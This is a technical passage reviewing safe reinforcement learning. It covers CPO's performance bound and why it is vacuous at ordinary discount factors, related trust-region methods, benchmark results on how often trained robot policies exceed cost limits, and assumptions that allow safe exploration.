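The *cost advantage* of an action is the extra future cost of taking it once and then following the current policy as usual:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the expected future cost from state s, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the next action is a. Suppose that at some spot on the floor, the robot can expect 14 more steps in contact if it turns left and 6 if it turns right. If it turns each way half the time, V is 10, and the advantages are +4 for left and −4 for right. A new policy that turns left 60% of the time has an expected advantage of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 at this spot.

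Averaged over states, these advantages give the exact difference in cost between a new policy π′ and the current policy πₖ:

C(π′) − C(πₖ) = (1/(1 − γ)) E[ A(s, a) ],  with s from π′ and a from π′.

The average runs over the states that the new policy would visit, and the algorithm has no data on those. CPO therefore uses the states that the current policy visited, which gives the *surrogate cost*

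L(π′) = C(πₖ) + (1/(1 − γ)) E[ A(s, a) ],  with s from πₖ and a from π′.

A small example shows the error this causes. The robot enters a narrow corridor with probability 0.1, and once inside it speeds up with probability 0.1. If it speeds up, it gets stuck for 100 steps. Without discounting, the expected cost is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1. A new policy doubles both probabilities, so its true cost is 4. The surrogate adds 1 for entering more often and 1 for speeding up more often, for a total of 3. It misses the product of the two changes because it weights the change in speeding up by the old probability of being in the corridor. With a limit of 3, the update would pass the check but exceed the limit by 1. If the changes are ten times smaller, the missing product is a hundred times smaller, which is the reason for keeping the new policy close to the old one.

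### The worst-case cost of the next policy

CPO measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states that the current policy visits. The policies within a divergence of δ form the *trust region*. (This δ has nothing to do with the tolerated share of bad episodes in a chance constraint.) For a policy that draws a single action from a bell curve of fixed width, δ = 0.01 lets the mean move by about 0.14 standard deviations. The CPO update chooses the policy that maximises the expected reward advantage, subject to

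L(π′) ≤ d  and  average KL divergence ≤ δ.

Achiam and colleagues bound the error of the surrogate in three steps. Let ε be the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The error is then at most ε/(1 − γ) times the difference between the two policies' state distributions, summed over all states. That difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average *total variation* between the policies, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. Finally, the average total variation is at most √(δ/2), by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. Multiplying the three gives their Proposition 2: if πₖ₊₁ solves the CPO update, then

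C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

This result is better in form than most of those for multiplier methods, because it applies to every policy the update produces, including the last, rather than to an average over iterates. The excess does not build up over updates, because each bound starts from the limit d, not from the previous policy's cost. The result also holds for any set of policies that contains the current one, so a neural network does not have to be able to represent every policy.

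With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is 0.1414 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400. For a limit of 25, the theorem thus guarantees that the next policy's discounted cost is at most about 1,425. If the cost of each step is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the guarantee is true but rules nothing out. The value ε = 1 is not extreme, since it means only that the new policy's choice of action adds one step of contact in the worst state.

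| Discount factor γ | Largest possible discounted cost | Excess allowed for δ = 0.01, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5,600 |

With these values of δ and ε, the bound is vacuous for any γ above about 0.88, a horizon of roughly eight steps. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 in all their experiments, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10. In their smallest task, a point robot collects apples among eight bombs in episodes of 15 steps. Each bomb adds a cost of 1, so a bound that allows the cost to exceed its limit by 5,600 does not constrain the robot.

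The weakness comes from the bound on the difference between the state distributions. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows a difference of 14, but two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2 by this measure. If the policies differ with probability 7% at each step, they will almost certainly act differently at least once within 100 steps, and in the worst case one such difference sends the robot to another part of the floor for good. Capping the difference at 2 would still leave an excess of 200. A smaller trust region would help, but δ would have to be about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to reduce the excess to 2.5 with ε = 1.

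Achiam and colleagues also give an update that keeps every policy within the limit, provided that the first policy is feasible and the error coefficients are large enough. It adds the worst-case error to the surrogate cost before comparing the sum with d. They set this update aside because its steps would be too small. For example, suppose that the current cost is 20, the limit is 25, and an update leaves the surrogate cost unchanged. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the new policy can differ from the old by a KL divergence of at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. The mean of the bell curve could then move by at most 0.0005 standard deviations, 280 times less than in CPO. CPO's trust region makes larger steps practical, but allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to the excess term.

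*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which extends this approach to state-wise constraints, also finds that the theoretical coefficients give very small steps and uses a trust region instead.

### From the theorem to the algorithm

Proposition 2 assumes an exact solution of the CPO update, but the implementation departs from it in six places, so even this vacuous bound does not strictly apply in practice.

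1. *Linearised cost.* The program replaces the surrogate cost with a linear function of the network's parameters. The true surrogate is curved, so a step that satisfies the linear constraint may have a surrogate cost above d. This removes the first term of the bound, the claim that the surrogate is within the limit.
2. *Quadratic divergence.* A quadratic approximation replaces the KL divergence, and an iterative solver handles the resulting equations approximately. The actual divergence can exceed δ, so the factor √(2δ) no longer holds.
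3. *Sampled gradients.* The program estimates the current cost and all gradients from a batch of rollouts. For the simulated humanoid, Achiam and colleagues used 50,000 steps per batch, or about 50 full-length episodes. Consider a robot that jams for 250 steps in 14% of its episodes. Its expected cost is 35, but in about 28% of such batches its measured cost would be 25 or less. The theorem is about true expectations and holds with certainty. With sampling, the certainty is gone, and no stated probability takes its place.
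4. *Learned critic.* The advantages come partly from a cost critic. For the more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues had to shift weight from observed costs to the critic, because the estimated cost gradients were otherwise far too large and the algorithm took unsafe steps. But a critic has estimator bias, so larger batches alone would not restore the bound.
5. *Line search.* The program shortens the proposed step until the estimated surrogate cost and divergence are acceptable. This corrects the linear and quadratic approximations, but only on the same batch and with the same critic. A check of estimates thus replaces the theorem's condition on the true surrogate.
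6. *Recovery step.* If the current policy is so far above the limit that no policy in the trust region appears to satisfy it, the program takes the step that reduces the cost fastest and ignores the reward. The CPO update has no solution in this case, so Proposition 2 does not apply and the whole bound is gone.

Nobody can measure ε either, because it is a maximum over all states, including those the robot has never visited. Wachi and colleagues were therefore right that CPO has no theoretical guarantee, at least as it is used in practice.

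To guard against these errors, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned prediction of the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. The algorithm therefore constrains a quantity larger than the true cost. In their tests, this almost made up for the approximation errors, and the average constrained cost settled close to the limit on every task. This is evidence that the surrogate is often accurate for small steps, but a bound that permits an excess of 5,600 is too loose to explain the result.

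Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, write that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it. They attribute this to noisy advantage estimates and to the constraint having no effect until the policy is close to the limit. A full-length reward step can therefore move the policy straight toward the limit, where a small error in the estimated cost is enough to carry it across.

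### Projections and barriers

Several methods keep the surrogate and the trust region but change how the update uses them. Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) first takes a trust-region step for reward alone, then moves to the nearest policy whose surrogate cost is within the limit. *CSPO* (2026) notes that this simplifies the update but enforces feasibility only after the reward step.

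Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove exactly the same excess as for CPO when the current policy is feasible. They also cover the case in which it is not. If the current cost is above the limit by b, the excess becomes

√(2(δ + αb²))·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²,

where α is smaller the more steeply the cost responds to the parameters. The term αb² is the divergence of the shortest step back to the limit, by the linear and quadratic approximations. CPO needs its recovery step precisely when this term exceeds δ. PCPO therefore has a bound where CPO has none, but it is more than √2 times as large as before, or above 1,980 in the example. The implementation of PCPO uses the same linear and quadratic approximations as CPO. Yang and colleagues argue that these are accurate for small steps, which is reasonable but is not a bound.

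FOCOPS, the method in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), first solves for the best update among all possible policies, where the problem has a nearly closed-form solution. It then trains the network to fit that solution on sampled states. This avoids the linearised problem and the large matrix in CPO, but the fit is imperfect, which adds another error. The paper claims only an "approximate upper bound" on the worst violation.

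CUP also projects after a reward step. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes CUP's surrogates as coming from more general performance bounds that account for how implementations usually estimate advantages. This brings the theory closer to the fourth item on the list above. But the safety guarantee in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) is asymptotic. It holds as the coefficients in its bound go to zero, so it does not ensure that a policy is within the limit after a given number of updates.

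The most interesting change is in Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), by Milosevic and colleagues. It adds a barrier to the divergence itself, so that the distance to a policy grows without bound as its cost approaches the limit. Let m be the current margin below the limit and m′ the margin of the new policy. With a logarithmic barrier of weight 1, the added distance is

m/m′ − 1 − ln(m/m′).

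If the cost is 20 and the limit is 25, the margin m is 5. A new policy with a cost of 24 would be at a distance of at least 2.4, far outside a trust region of δ = 0.01. The cost can rise to about 20.6 at most, and each update can use up no more than about 13% of the remaining margin. Starting from a safe policy, the exact update never breaks the limit. It doesn't need the tiny steps that CPO would need for a provable guarantee, because it uses the new policy's true cost and so needs no allowance for error.

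The new policy's true cost is not available, however. Milosevic and colleagues say that the exact update cannot be computed, and they replace the true cost with CPO's surrogate. The barrier keeps only the *surrogate* below the limit, so the true cost may again exceed the limit by the error term of Proposition 2. Leaving a few units of margin unused makes little difference to a bound of 1,400, but it may well matter in practice, because a policy that approaches the limit slowly gives the rising cost more chances to show up in the estimates. If an error carries the policy over the limit, the barrier is undefined, and C-TRPO falls back on a recovery step like CPO's.

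*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) also extends the bound to a chance constraint on the total cost of an episode. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability of a large value using only the mean and the standard deviation. If the mean cost plus three standard deviations is within the limit, at most 10% of episodes exceed it. With a limit of 25, the grazing policy passes this test, since its cost is always exactly 25. The jamming policy has a standard deviation of 75 and fails by a wide margin, although only 10% of its episodes exceed the limit, so the test can reject policies that satisfy the chance constraint.

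The theorem for this method has the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)² as CPO's. Tangri and Calliess point out that the bound loosens as γ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks to match. They add that the bound leaves out estimation error, as CPO's does, and does not cover their recovery steps.

None of these changes gives a usable bound on the cost of the next policy at ordinary discount factors. C-TRPO comes closest in principle, but it requires knowing the quantity that a model-free method has to estimate.

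### When recovery leads to a safe but poor policy

The recovery step can also permanently reduce the reward. Wagner and colleagues show this with a deterministic, two-decision example in which the cost limit is zero. From the start, action a leads to a second state, where the robot earns a reward of 1, while action b earns nothing. In the second state, action a causes a collision and action b is safe. The best policy takes a and then b, which earns γ at no cost.

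Let p and q be the probabilities of taking a at the start and in the second state, and suppose both begin strictly between 0 and 1. The expected cost is proportional to pq, so it is zero only if p = 0 or q = 0. But a policy that never takes an action the current policy sometimes takes is infinitely far from it in KL divergence. No policy in the trust region therefore meets the limit, and CPO stays in recovery forever.

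Each recovery step reduces pq as far as the trust region allows. Reducing q alone would eventually remove the danger and keep the reward. But reducing p also lowers the cost, and raising p never does, so p never rises and the reward, γp, never exceeds its initial value. If p and q both start at ½, γ is 0.99 and the steps are very small, q tends to 0 and p settles at about one third, so the robot learns to avoid the collision but also goes less often to the place where it could earn its reward.

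The example depends on the limit being zero. With a small positive limit, recovery would end once q was low enough, and the reward step could then raise p again. But zero is the natural limit for a designer who wants no collisions. Wagner and colleagues also found signs of the same problem in a simulated driving task, where the updates of CPO and C-TRPO were mostly at right angles to the direction of increasing reward or pointed away from it.

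Their method, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), requires only part of the possible cost reduction. Let c* be the lowest cost that any policy in the trust region attains. The idealised update maximises reward subject to

C(π′) ≤ C(πₖ) − β(C(πₖ) − c*)  and  average KL divergence ≤ δ,

where the *safety bias* β is between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 40 and the lowest attainable cost is 36, then β = 0.75 requires a cost of at most 37. The rest of the freedom in the trust region can go towards reward. This update always has a solution, so it needs no separate recovery step. With β = 1 it reduces to CPO's, including the recovery step, except that it breaks ties in favour of reward. In the two-decision example, a β below 1 lets the update spend more of its allowance on q and leave p alone, or raise it.

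Wagner and colleagues prove that in a finite Markov decision process, the cost under this update converges from any initial policy to the lowest cost any policy can achieve. If β is less than 1, the reward also converges to the best reward among the policies with that lowest cost. When a policy with zero cost exists, the cost therefore goes to zero, and the robot in the example ends up taking a and then b.

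Like the proof of the duality theorem, this proof mixes occupation measures. If the sequence stalled at too high a cost, mixing in a small amount of a lower-cost policy would reduce the cost further while staying inside the trust region, which contradicts the stall. A similar mixture with the best zero-cost policy shows that the sequence cannot stall at too low a reward. This second argument requires β < 1 because the mixture achieves only part of the greatest possible cost reduction.

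This theorem avoids the constant that makes CPO's bound vacuous, but it requires finitely many states and actions, an exact solution of the update over all policies, and the true reward and cost of every candidate policy. It also gives no rate of convergence. The cost never rises from one iterate to the next, but no theorem gives the number of updates needed to bring it below a given level, so there is no guarantee that the policy's cost is below that level when training stops.

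Wagner and colleagues' implementation computes one step that is best for reward and another that is best for cost, then takes a weighted average of the two. For this version, they prove that if the cost gradient is not zero, some sufficiently short step along the average lowers the cost. If β < 1, the reward gradient is not zero, and the cost step does not point against that gradient, then some sufficiently short step also does not lower the reward.

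The local result assumes exact gradients and concerns only the direction of change, so a policy can improve at every update and still be far from safe. The main version of the program estimates advantages from observed returns without a critic, which removes the bias a critic would introduce but not the sampling noise. None of the methods Wagner and colleagues tested came close to perfect safety on the harder simulated tasks, and they recommend adding safeguards when the policy is deployed.

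## How often trained policies break their limits in benchmarks

The theorems for multiplier and trust-region methods give no usable bound on the final policy's cost, so the case for these methods depends on experiments. Most of these experiments use one family of simulated robot tasks.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

OpenAI released the original set, Safety Gym, in 2019. It has three robots: Point, which can turn and drive; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. In the Goal task, the robot has to travel to a series of goal positions. In Push, it has to move a box to those positions, and in Button, it has to touch whichever button is highlighted.

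*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the set after software it relied on stopped receiving updates. It added more robots, a Circle task with a boundary that the robot must not cross, and velocity tasks. In the velocity tasks, simulated walkers and swimmers earn more reward the faster they move but incur a cost above a speed limit. In the navigation tasks, the cost comes from events such as entering a hazard zone, hitting a pillar or displacing a fragile vase. Level 2 of a task is harder than level 1 because it has more hazards.

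The customary cost limit is 25 per episode. If each step of contact adds 1 to the cost, the robot may spend 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode in contact. The limit isn't based on anything specific to the tasks, and its strictness varies considerably between them. Plain PPO, which ignores the cost, averaged a cost of 48 on level 1 of the Goal task with the Point robot ("Point Goal") and 960 on the velocity task with a humanoid. Meeting the limit therefore requires cutting PPO's cost by about half on Point Goal and by 97% on the humanoid task.

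Ji and colleagues report results for eight single-robot constrained methods. They score each method by its mean episode cost over ten test rounds with several random seeds, and treat a mean of 25 or less as compliance. The following counts show how many tasks each method exceeded that limit on.

| Method | Navigation tasks over the limit (of 20, level 1) | Velocity tasks over the limit (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
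| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 | 1 |
| CUP | 9 | 0 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 11 | 0 |
| PCPO | 11 | 0 |
| CPO | 12 | 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 13 | 1 |
| RCPO | 13 | 0 |

In total, the methods exceeded the limit in 87 of 160 navigation results and 4 of 48 velocity results. Ji and colleagues write that every constrained method stayed within the limit on the velocity tasks, but their table shows these four exceptions. The largest is a cost of 60 for TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a Lagrange multiplier with the trust-region update that CPO also builds on.

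Some of the 87 overshoots may be due to sampling noise. A method that held its expected cost at exactly the limit of 25, as multiplier methods try to do, would still measure above it about half the time. But noise is a poor explanation for the largest overshoots. The mean cost was at least twice the limit in 32 of the 160 navigation results, and CUP reached 137 on a Button task.

Some policies keep their mean cost below 25 only because they hardly do the task. On level 2 of Goal with the Doggo robot, seven of the eight methods had a cost of exactly zero, but none of the eight earned a reward above 0.3, compared with 42 for plain PPO.

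### The share of episodes without a violation

Because the mean cost does not distinguish brief contact from getting stuck, Wagner and colleagues also measured the *safety probability*, the share of episodes with no violation. They compared their method, SB-TRPO, which requires only part of the possible cost reduction from each update, with ten baselines that had a cost limit of 0. Each method trained for 20 million steps in five separate runs on each of seven tasks (five navigation tasks at level 2 and two velocity tasks). The results for Point Goal follow.

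| Method | Episodes without a violation | Mean cost | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 0.88 | 8.7 | −2.5 |
| CPO | 0.86 | 9.3 | −1.5 |
| RCPO | 0.85 | 12 | 0.0 |
| PCPO | 0.81 | 18 | −1.6 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 0.81 | 17 | −2.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.79 | 17 | 0.1 |
| SB-TRPO | 0.68 | 18 | 2.4 |
| P3O (PPO with a capped penalty) | 0.64 | 36 | 0.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.47 | 42 | 2.8 |
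| FOCOPS | 0.34 | 88 | 6.5 |
| CUP | 0.15 | 110 | 7.2 |

No method was both safe and useful on this task. The six methods with the fewest violations earned rewards near or below zero, and every method that earned a reward above 1 broke the limit in at least 32% of its episodes. The task rewards movement towards the goal, so a negative total means that the robot moved away from it on balance. In videos of the similar Car Goal task, Wagner and colleagues saw the CPO and C-TRPO robots avoid the area with the goals and hazards.

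Seven of the eleven methods had a mean cost below 25, so they would have passed the usual test even though 12% to 32% of their episodes contained a violation. PCPO and SB-TRPO both had a mean cost of 18, but PCPO had fewer episodes with violations and a higher cost in each, about 95 compared with 56 for SB-TRPO. On the velocity task with a swimming robot, CUP had a lower mean cost than SB-TRPO (0.14 compared with 0.87) but violations in more of its episodes (10% compared with 2%).

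The velocity tasks were much easier. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that must not move too fast, CPO and SB-TRPO both had no violations in the episodes measured, with rewards of 880 and 860. PPO-Lagrangian, however, was free of violations in only 58% of its episodes, and C-TRPO had no violations but a reward of just 4.2.

Wagner and colleagues also reran four baselines with a limit of 15. On the swimming task, the share of CPO's episodes without a violation fell from 99% to 0.1%, and the other three baselines ended at 1% or less. The policies behaved like the grazing policy, using some of the permitted 15 in nearly every episode.

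These shares come from the last 50 episodes of each training run, not from a separate test of the finished network. Each update used 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, so the last 50 episodes span two or three successive policies. The policies were also still adding random noise to their actions, which training requires. Without the noise, a policy could break the limit more or less often. Even if none of 250 episodes broke the limit, rare failures would still be possible.

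### Zero and negative limits

In *GUARD*, a separate benchmark with eight robots, including arms and a drone, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) set the cost limit to zero for every constrained method, as a designer who wants no violations naturally would. To make the comparison fair, they built all the methods on the same trust-region algorithm, with the same network size and training procedure. CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods reduced the cost but had difficulty eliminating violations.

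GUARD is less clear about which methods are safest. In their overall results, Zhao and colleagues write that methods with a separate layer for correcting actions reduce cost better than CPO, PCPO and Lagrangian methods. But in a comparison over four selected tasks, they rank the correction methods last for safety and Lagrangian methods first.

One study replaced static hazards with "ghosts" that move towards the robot, and found that most constrained methods then appeared safer. But it measured each method's cost as a fraction of an unconstrained policy's cost, and the unconstrained policy's cost rose sharply when the hazards moved. A method's fraction can fall while its number of violations rises, so this result does not show that the methods cope well with harder constraints.

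A limit of zero may not be enough to prevent violations, so *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested negative limits on Safety Gym. CPO came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with −1.0, but its reward dropped sharply. No policy can meet a negative limit, so CPO never leaves its recovery step. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it did with a limit of zero.

He and colleagues then changed the cost itself. In place of a cost for being inside a hazard, they charged the robot for every step that took it closer to the nearest one:

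cₜ = max( dₜ₋₁ − dₜ, 0 ),

where dₜ is the distance to that hazard at step t. CPO quickly learned a policy without violations, again at the expense of reward, while PPO-Lagrangian ended with almost none and a satisfactory reward. When they removed the maximum, so that moving away earned a credit, both methods failed. The likely reason is that the robot could then pay for each approach with a retreat and keep the total at or below zero.

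None of their handmade costs suited both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, so they used an evolutionary search to find one that did. Each candidate was a neural network with 41 parameters that added a cost based on the robot's distance sensors. The search trained both algorithms with each of 50 candidates, kept the best tenth, varied them at random and repeated. The winning cost brought both algorithms to zero measured violations on the task used for the search and on three other combinations of task and obstacle. With the Doggo robot, however, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero, and CPO learned nothing useful.

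A map of the winning cost shows that it penalizes the robot for being near a hazard, so the search had in effect produced a safety margin. A handmade margin also eliminated the violations, but with a lower reward. The sum of the original and added costs never reached its limit of zero in training, so the algorithm still broke the constraint it was given, but it did so by entering the extra margin and not by colliding with hazards.

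This is a practical way to reduce collisions, but it does not provide a guarantee. The search selects cost functions by counting violations in simulation, so it needs a setting where thousands of collisions do no harm. He et al. also caution that the selected cost function depends on the features of Safety Gym and might not suit other algorithms.

### Industrial planning tasks

Tasks in which robots move among obstacles are a narrow basis for general claims about constrained learning. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) offers nine tasks from operations research, the study of planning and scheduling problems in industry. In one, the policy decides which power stations to run and how much each should produce. Once switched on or off, a generator must stay that way for a minimum time. It can change its output only gradually and must not overload the transmission lines. In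 another task, the policy buys raw materials and mixes them into products that must meet quality specifications.

Existing algorithms handled some of these tasks, but other tasks exposed what Ramanujam and colleagues call fundamental limitations. Many of the constraints apply at every step, unlike a collision budget. Some actions combine yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities, whereas the standard robot tasks involve only continuous ones.

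The meaning of a violation also varies between tasks. In several of them, the simulator corrects an impossible action before executing it, for example by reducing a batch to the material in stock, and assigns a cost for the correction. The cost therefore measures how far the policy's proposed actions were from feasible, not the damage they did. A real plant would need another component to make the same corrections. In the scheduling tasks, the cost also sums penalties for several kinds of violation, so equal totals can represent very different failures.

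### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Wagner and colleagues and He and colleagues were each testing their own ideas, and such comparisons tend to favour the new method even when done carefully. The experimenters chose SB-TRPO's one new setting, the safety bias, after trying values between 0.6 and 0.9. They ran the ten baselines with the default settings of SafePO, the algorithm library that accompanies Safety-Gymnasium. SafePO's settings were published for use with a limit of 25, and nobody tuned the baselines for a limit of zero.

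The rerun with a limit of 15 gives some idea of how much this matters. Its main measure is the *safe reward*, which counts an episode's reward only if the episode has no violations.

| Point Goal | Episodes without a violation | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO, limit 0 | 0.88 | −2.2 |
| C-TRPO, limit 15 | 0.66 | 1.2 |
| RCPO, limit 0 | 0.85 | 0.0 |
| RCPO, limit 15 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| SB-TRPO | 0.68 | 1.6 |

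With the looser limit, C-TRPO and RCPO came close to SB-TRPO on both measures, and the remaining differences in safe reward are about as large as the variation between training runs. Most of SB-TRPO's apparent advantage on this task therefore comes from a different balance between safety and reward, which the older methods can also reach. On the Push task with the same robot, SB-TRPO remained clearly safer. Its users also don't have to find the right positive limit for each task.

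Small implementation choices can matter as much as the choice of method, so a table of results ranks particular programs with particular settings rather than algorithms alone. In a version of SB-TRPO with a learned critic, raising the safety bias from 0.75 to 0.8 increased the share of Point Goal episodes without violations from 51% to 69%. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO on level 1 of Point Goal and found mean costs of 27, 50 and 51. On a Button task, their version of FOCOPS had a cost of 30, while the original program had a cost of 150.

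The rankings of whole families of methods are also unstable. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit of 25 on half as many navigation tasks as CPO, and Lagrangian methods also came out ahead in GUARD's comparison over four tasks. But with a limit of zero on Point Goal, CPO had no violations in 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for PPO-Lagrangian.

A limit of zero is also a somewhat unfair test of Lagrangian methods, because no policy can stay strictly below it. Slater's condition therefore fails, and the methods' convergence theorems don't cover this case. But a designer who cannot tolerate collisions still needs a limit of zero or an equivalent.

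Setting the limit to zero does not produce zero violations on navigation tasks. This finding has better support than any ranking of methods, and it holds across different programs, robots and tasks, and for methods from every family. AutoCost and GUARD share two authors, so they are not fully independent, but a separate group ran the SB-TRPO experiments.

### Causes of the remaining violations

One cause is the multiplier update. When the limit is zero, the cost can never drop below it, so λ can rise but never fall. If λ climbs too high early in training, it stays too high. Wagner and colleagues argue that this makes the outcome very sensitive to λ's starting value. They did not vary that value, but the runs differed widely. On Hopper, TRPO-Lagrangian's share of episodes without a violation was 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs. Five runs would give roughly these figures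 if three never broke the limit and two broke it in every episode.

However, a multiplier that is too low can't fully explain the violations. In AutoCost's test, PPO-Lagrangian's violations stayed about the same when the limit was set to −1, even though that limit makes the multiplier rise by at least the step size η in every round, including rounds in which the robot touches nothing.

Sparse costs are a second plausible cause. On the velocity tasks, a robot that moves too fast incurs a cost at almost every step, so it gets constant feedback. In Goal and Push, it incurs a cost only when it touches something, so a near miss gives the same feedback as a safe pass. The dense cost in AutoCost is the most direct test of this idea, and it reduced violations to zero or nearly zero. But it also made the requirement stricter by penalizing the robot for approaching a hazard, so the improvement could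 have come from more frequent feedback, a wider margin, or both.

Ji and colleagues link the unstable results on navigation tasks to randomness, since goals keep moving to new random positions. But navigation tasks have both more randomness and rarer feedback than velocity tasks, so comparing the two kinds of task does not show which difference explains the instability.

Wagner and colleagues also suspect noise in the gradients, but they did not test this, for example by training with larger batches. Each update in their experiments used about 20 episodes. If 1% of episodes contain a violation, about 82% of such batches contain none, and a gradient computed only from observed costs is zero for those batches. Removing the last 1% of violations would therefore be very slow. But CPO's violation rate stopped falling at 14% on Point Goal, where only about 5% of batches would be free of violations,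 so a lack of observed violations cannot explain why it fell no further.

Some of the violations may reflect unfinished training. On a Button task, Wagner and colleagues trained SB-TRPO for more than twice the normal time, and both its reward and its safety were still improving at the end. The baselines had levelled off within the normal time, so longer training alone would probably not have helped them.

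## What can be guaranteed while learning in an unknown environment

A robot that learns in the real world has to stay within its cost limit during training as well as afterwards. Whether it can do so depends more on what the designer knows before training starts than on the algorithm.

### Why no learner can avoid every violation

Suppose the robot starts at a fork. One corridor is clear, but in the other the robot gets stuck against an obstacle for 100 steps, which exceeds the limit of 25 steps of contact. The corridors look the same from the fork, so the obstacle may be in either.

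Before the first episode the learner has no data, so it has to choose the same first policy wherever the obstacle is. Let p be the probability that this policy turns left. Its expected cost is 100p if the obstacle is on the left and 100(1 − p) if it is on the right. The two costs add up to 100, so at least one of them is no less than 50, which is twice the limit. No algorithm can avoid this, because it must choose the first policy before learning anything. If the constraint forbids collisions altogether, the first policy still has at least a 50% chance of colliding in one of the two cases.

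In this example, a single trip down either corridor settles the question, but in a larger environment the same question arises for each untried action. Müller and colleagues conclude that in an unknown CMDP, a learner cannot know that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once, so exploration without violations requires further assumptions. They regard this as a limitation of the CMDP model, not of their algorithm.

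### Assumptions that make safe exploration possible

The simplest remedy is a known safe policy. Suppose the robot can also stand still at the fork, and the designer knows that this has zero cost. The first policy can then stand still with probability 75% and turn left with probability 25%. Its expected cost is at most 25 wherever the obstacle is, so it is feasible. After four episodes on average, the robot turns left and learns which corridor is clear. This works because an expected-cost constraint allows a rare high-cost episode. If the constraint forbids every collision, the robot has to stand still forever and never learns where the obstacle is.

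Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to CMDPs with finitely many states and unknown transitions, rewards and costs. Their learner overestimates the reward of unfamiliar actions, which encourages exploration, and also overestimates their cost. It runs a policy only if even the high cost estimate is within the limit. With high probability, every policy it runs is then feasible. (Gradient methods can also start from a safe policy and move away from it in small steps.)

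The guarantee requires the learner to know a policy that satisfies every constraint by a margin, along with that policy's expected costs. If it knows the policy but not the costs, it can estimate them conservatively and keep the guarantee. If it knows neither, it has to search for a safe policy first, and the total violation is then at most a constant, regardless of the number of episodes. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest a rule-based controller with strict speed limits as the known safe policy. Their method also handles constraints on single time steps, but these limit the expected cost at that step, so the actual cost in an individual episode can still exceed the limit.

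Smooth costs allow a learner to judge places it has not visited. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, tested this idea on maps of terrain that a rover has to explore. Each state s has an unknown safety value, which must not fall below a threshold h. The rover knows a set of safe starting states and a constant L that limits how fast the value changes with distance. If l(s′) is a lower confidence bound on the value at a safe state s′, then another state s is safe whenever

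l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

Suppose the safety value is the steepest slope the rover can climb minus the slope of the ground, so the safety threshold h is 0. If the value at one spot is at least 10 degrees and changes by at most 2 degrees per metre, all ground within 5 metres is safe.

A rover may be unable to leave a state that is itself safe. SafeMDP, an algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, therefore lets the rover enter a state only if it can get there from the states already accepted and return to them through safe states. Among the accepted states, the algorithm finds those where a favourable measurement would enlarge the safe set, and it sends the rover to the most uncertain of these next. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen tolerance.

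This result is strong because it applies to each state the rover visits, not to an average. But it assumes finitely many states and known, deterministic transitions, so the only unknown is where the danger lies. A robot whose wheels slip does not meet the assumption about transitions. The smoothness assumption also fails at a cliff edge and for a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 on contact. The designer would need a smoother signal, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

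States can also be similar without being close together. If all carpeted areas affect the wheels in the same way, a robot can learn about braking on one carpet by driving slowly on another. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, represent such analogies with a probability distribution over possible environments, in which uncertainty about different states can be correlated. They consider it critical for safety that a learner can gain information about an action before taking it. The guarantee then depends on how accurate the analogy is. If one carpet is wet, experience from the dry ones can mislead the robot.

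Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. Theories of exploration usually assume that some policy leads from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. A crashed helicopter is an exception. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore accept an exploration policy only if, when someone recalls the robot at a random time, a return policy brings it home with at least a chosen probability, such as 99%. The same return policy has to work across the possible environments. For example, if the way back is equally likely to be on the left or the right and the robot cannot tell which, a return route exists, but the robot cannot rely on finding it.

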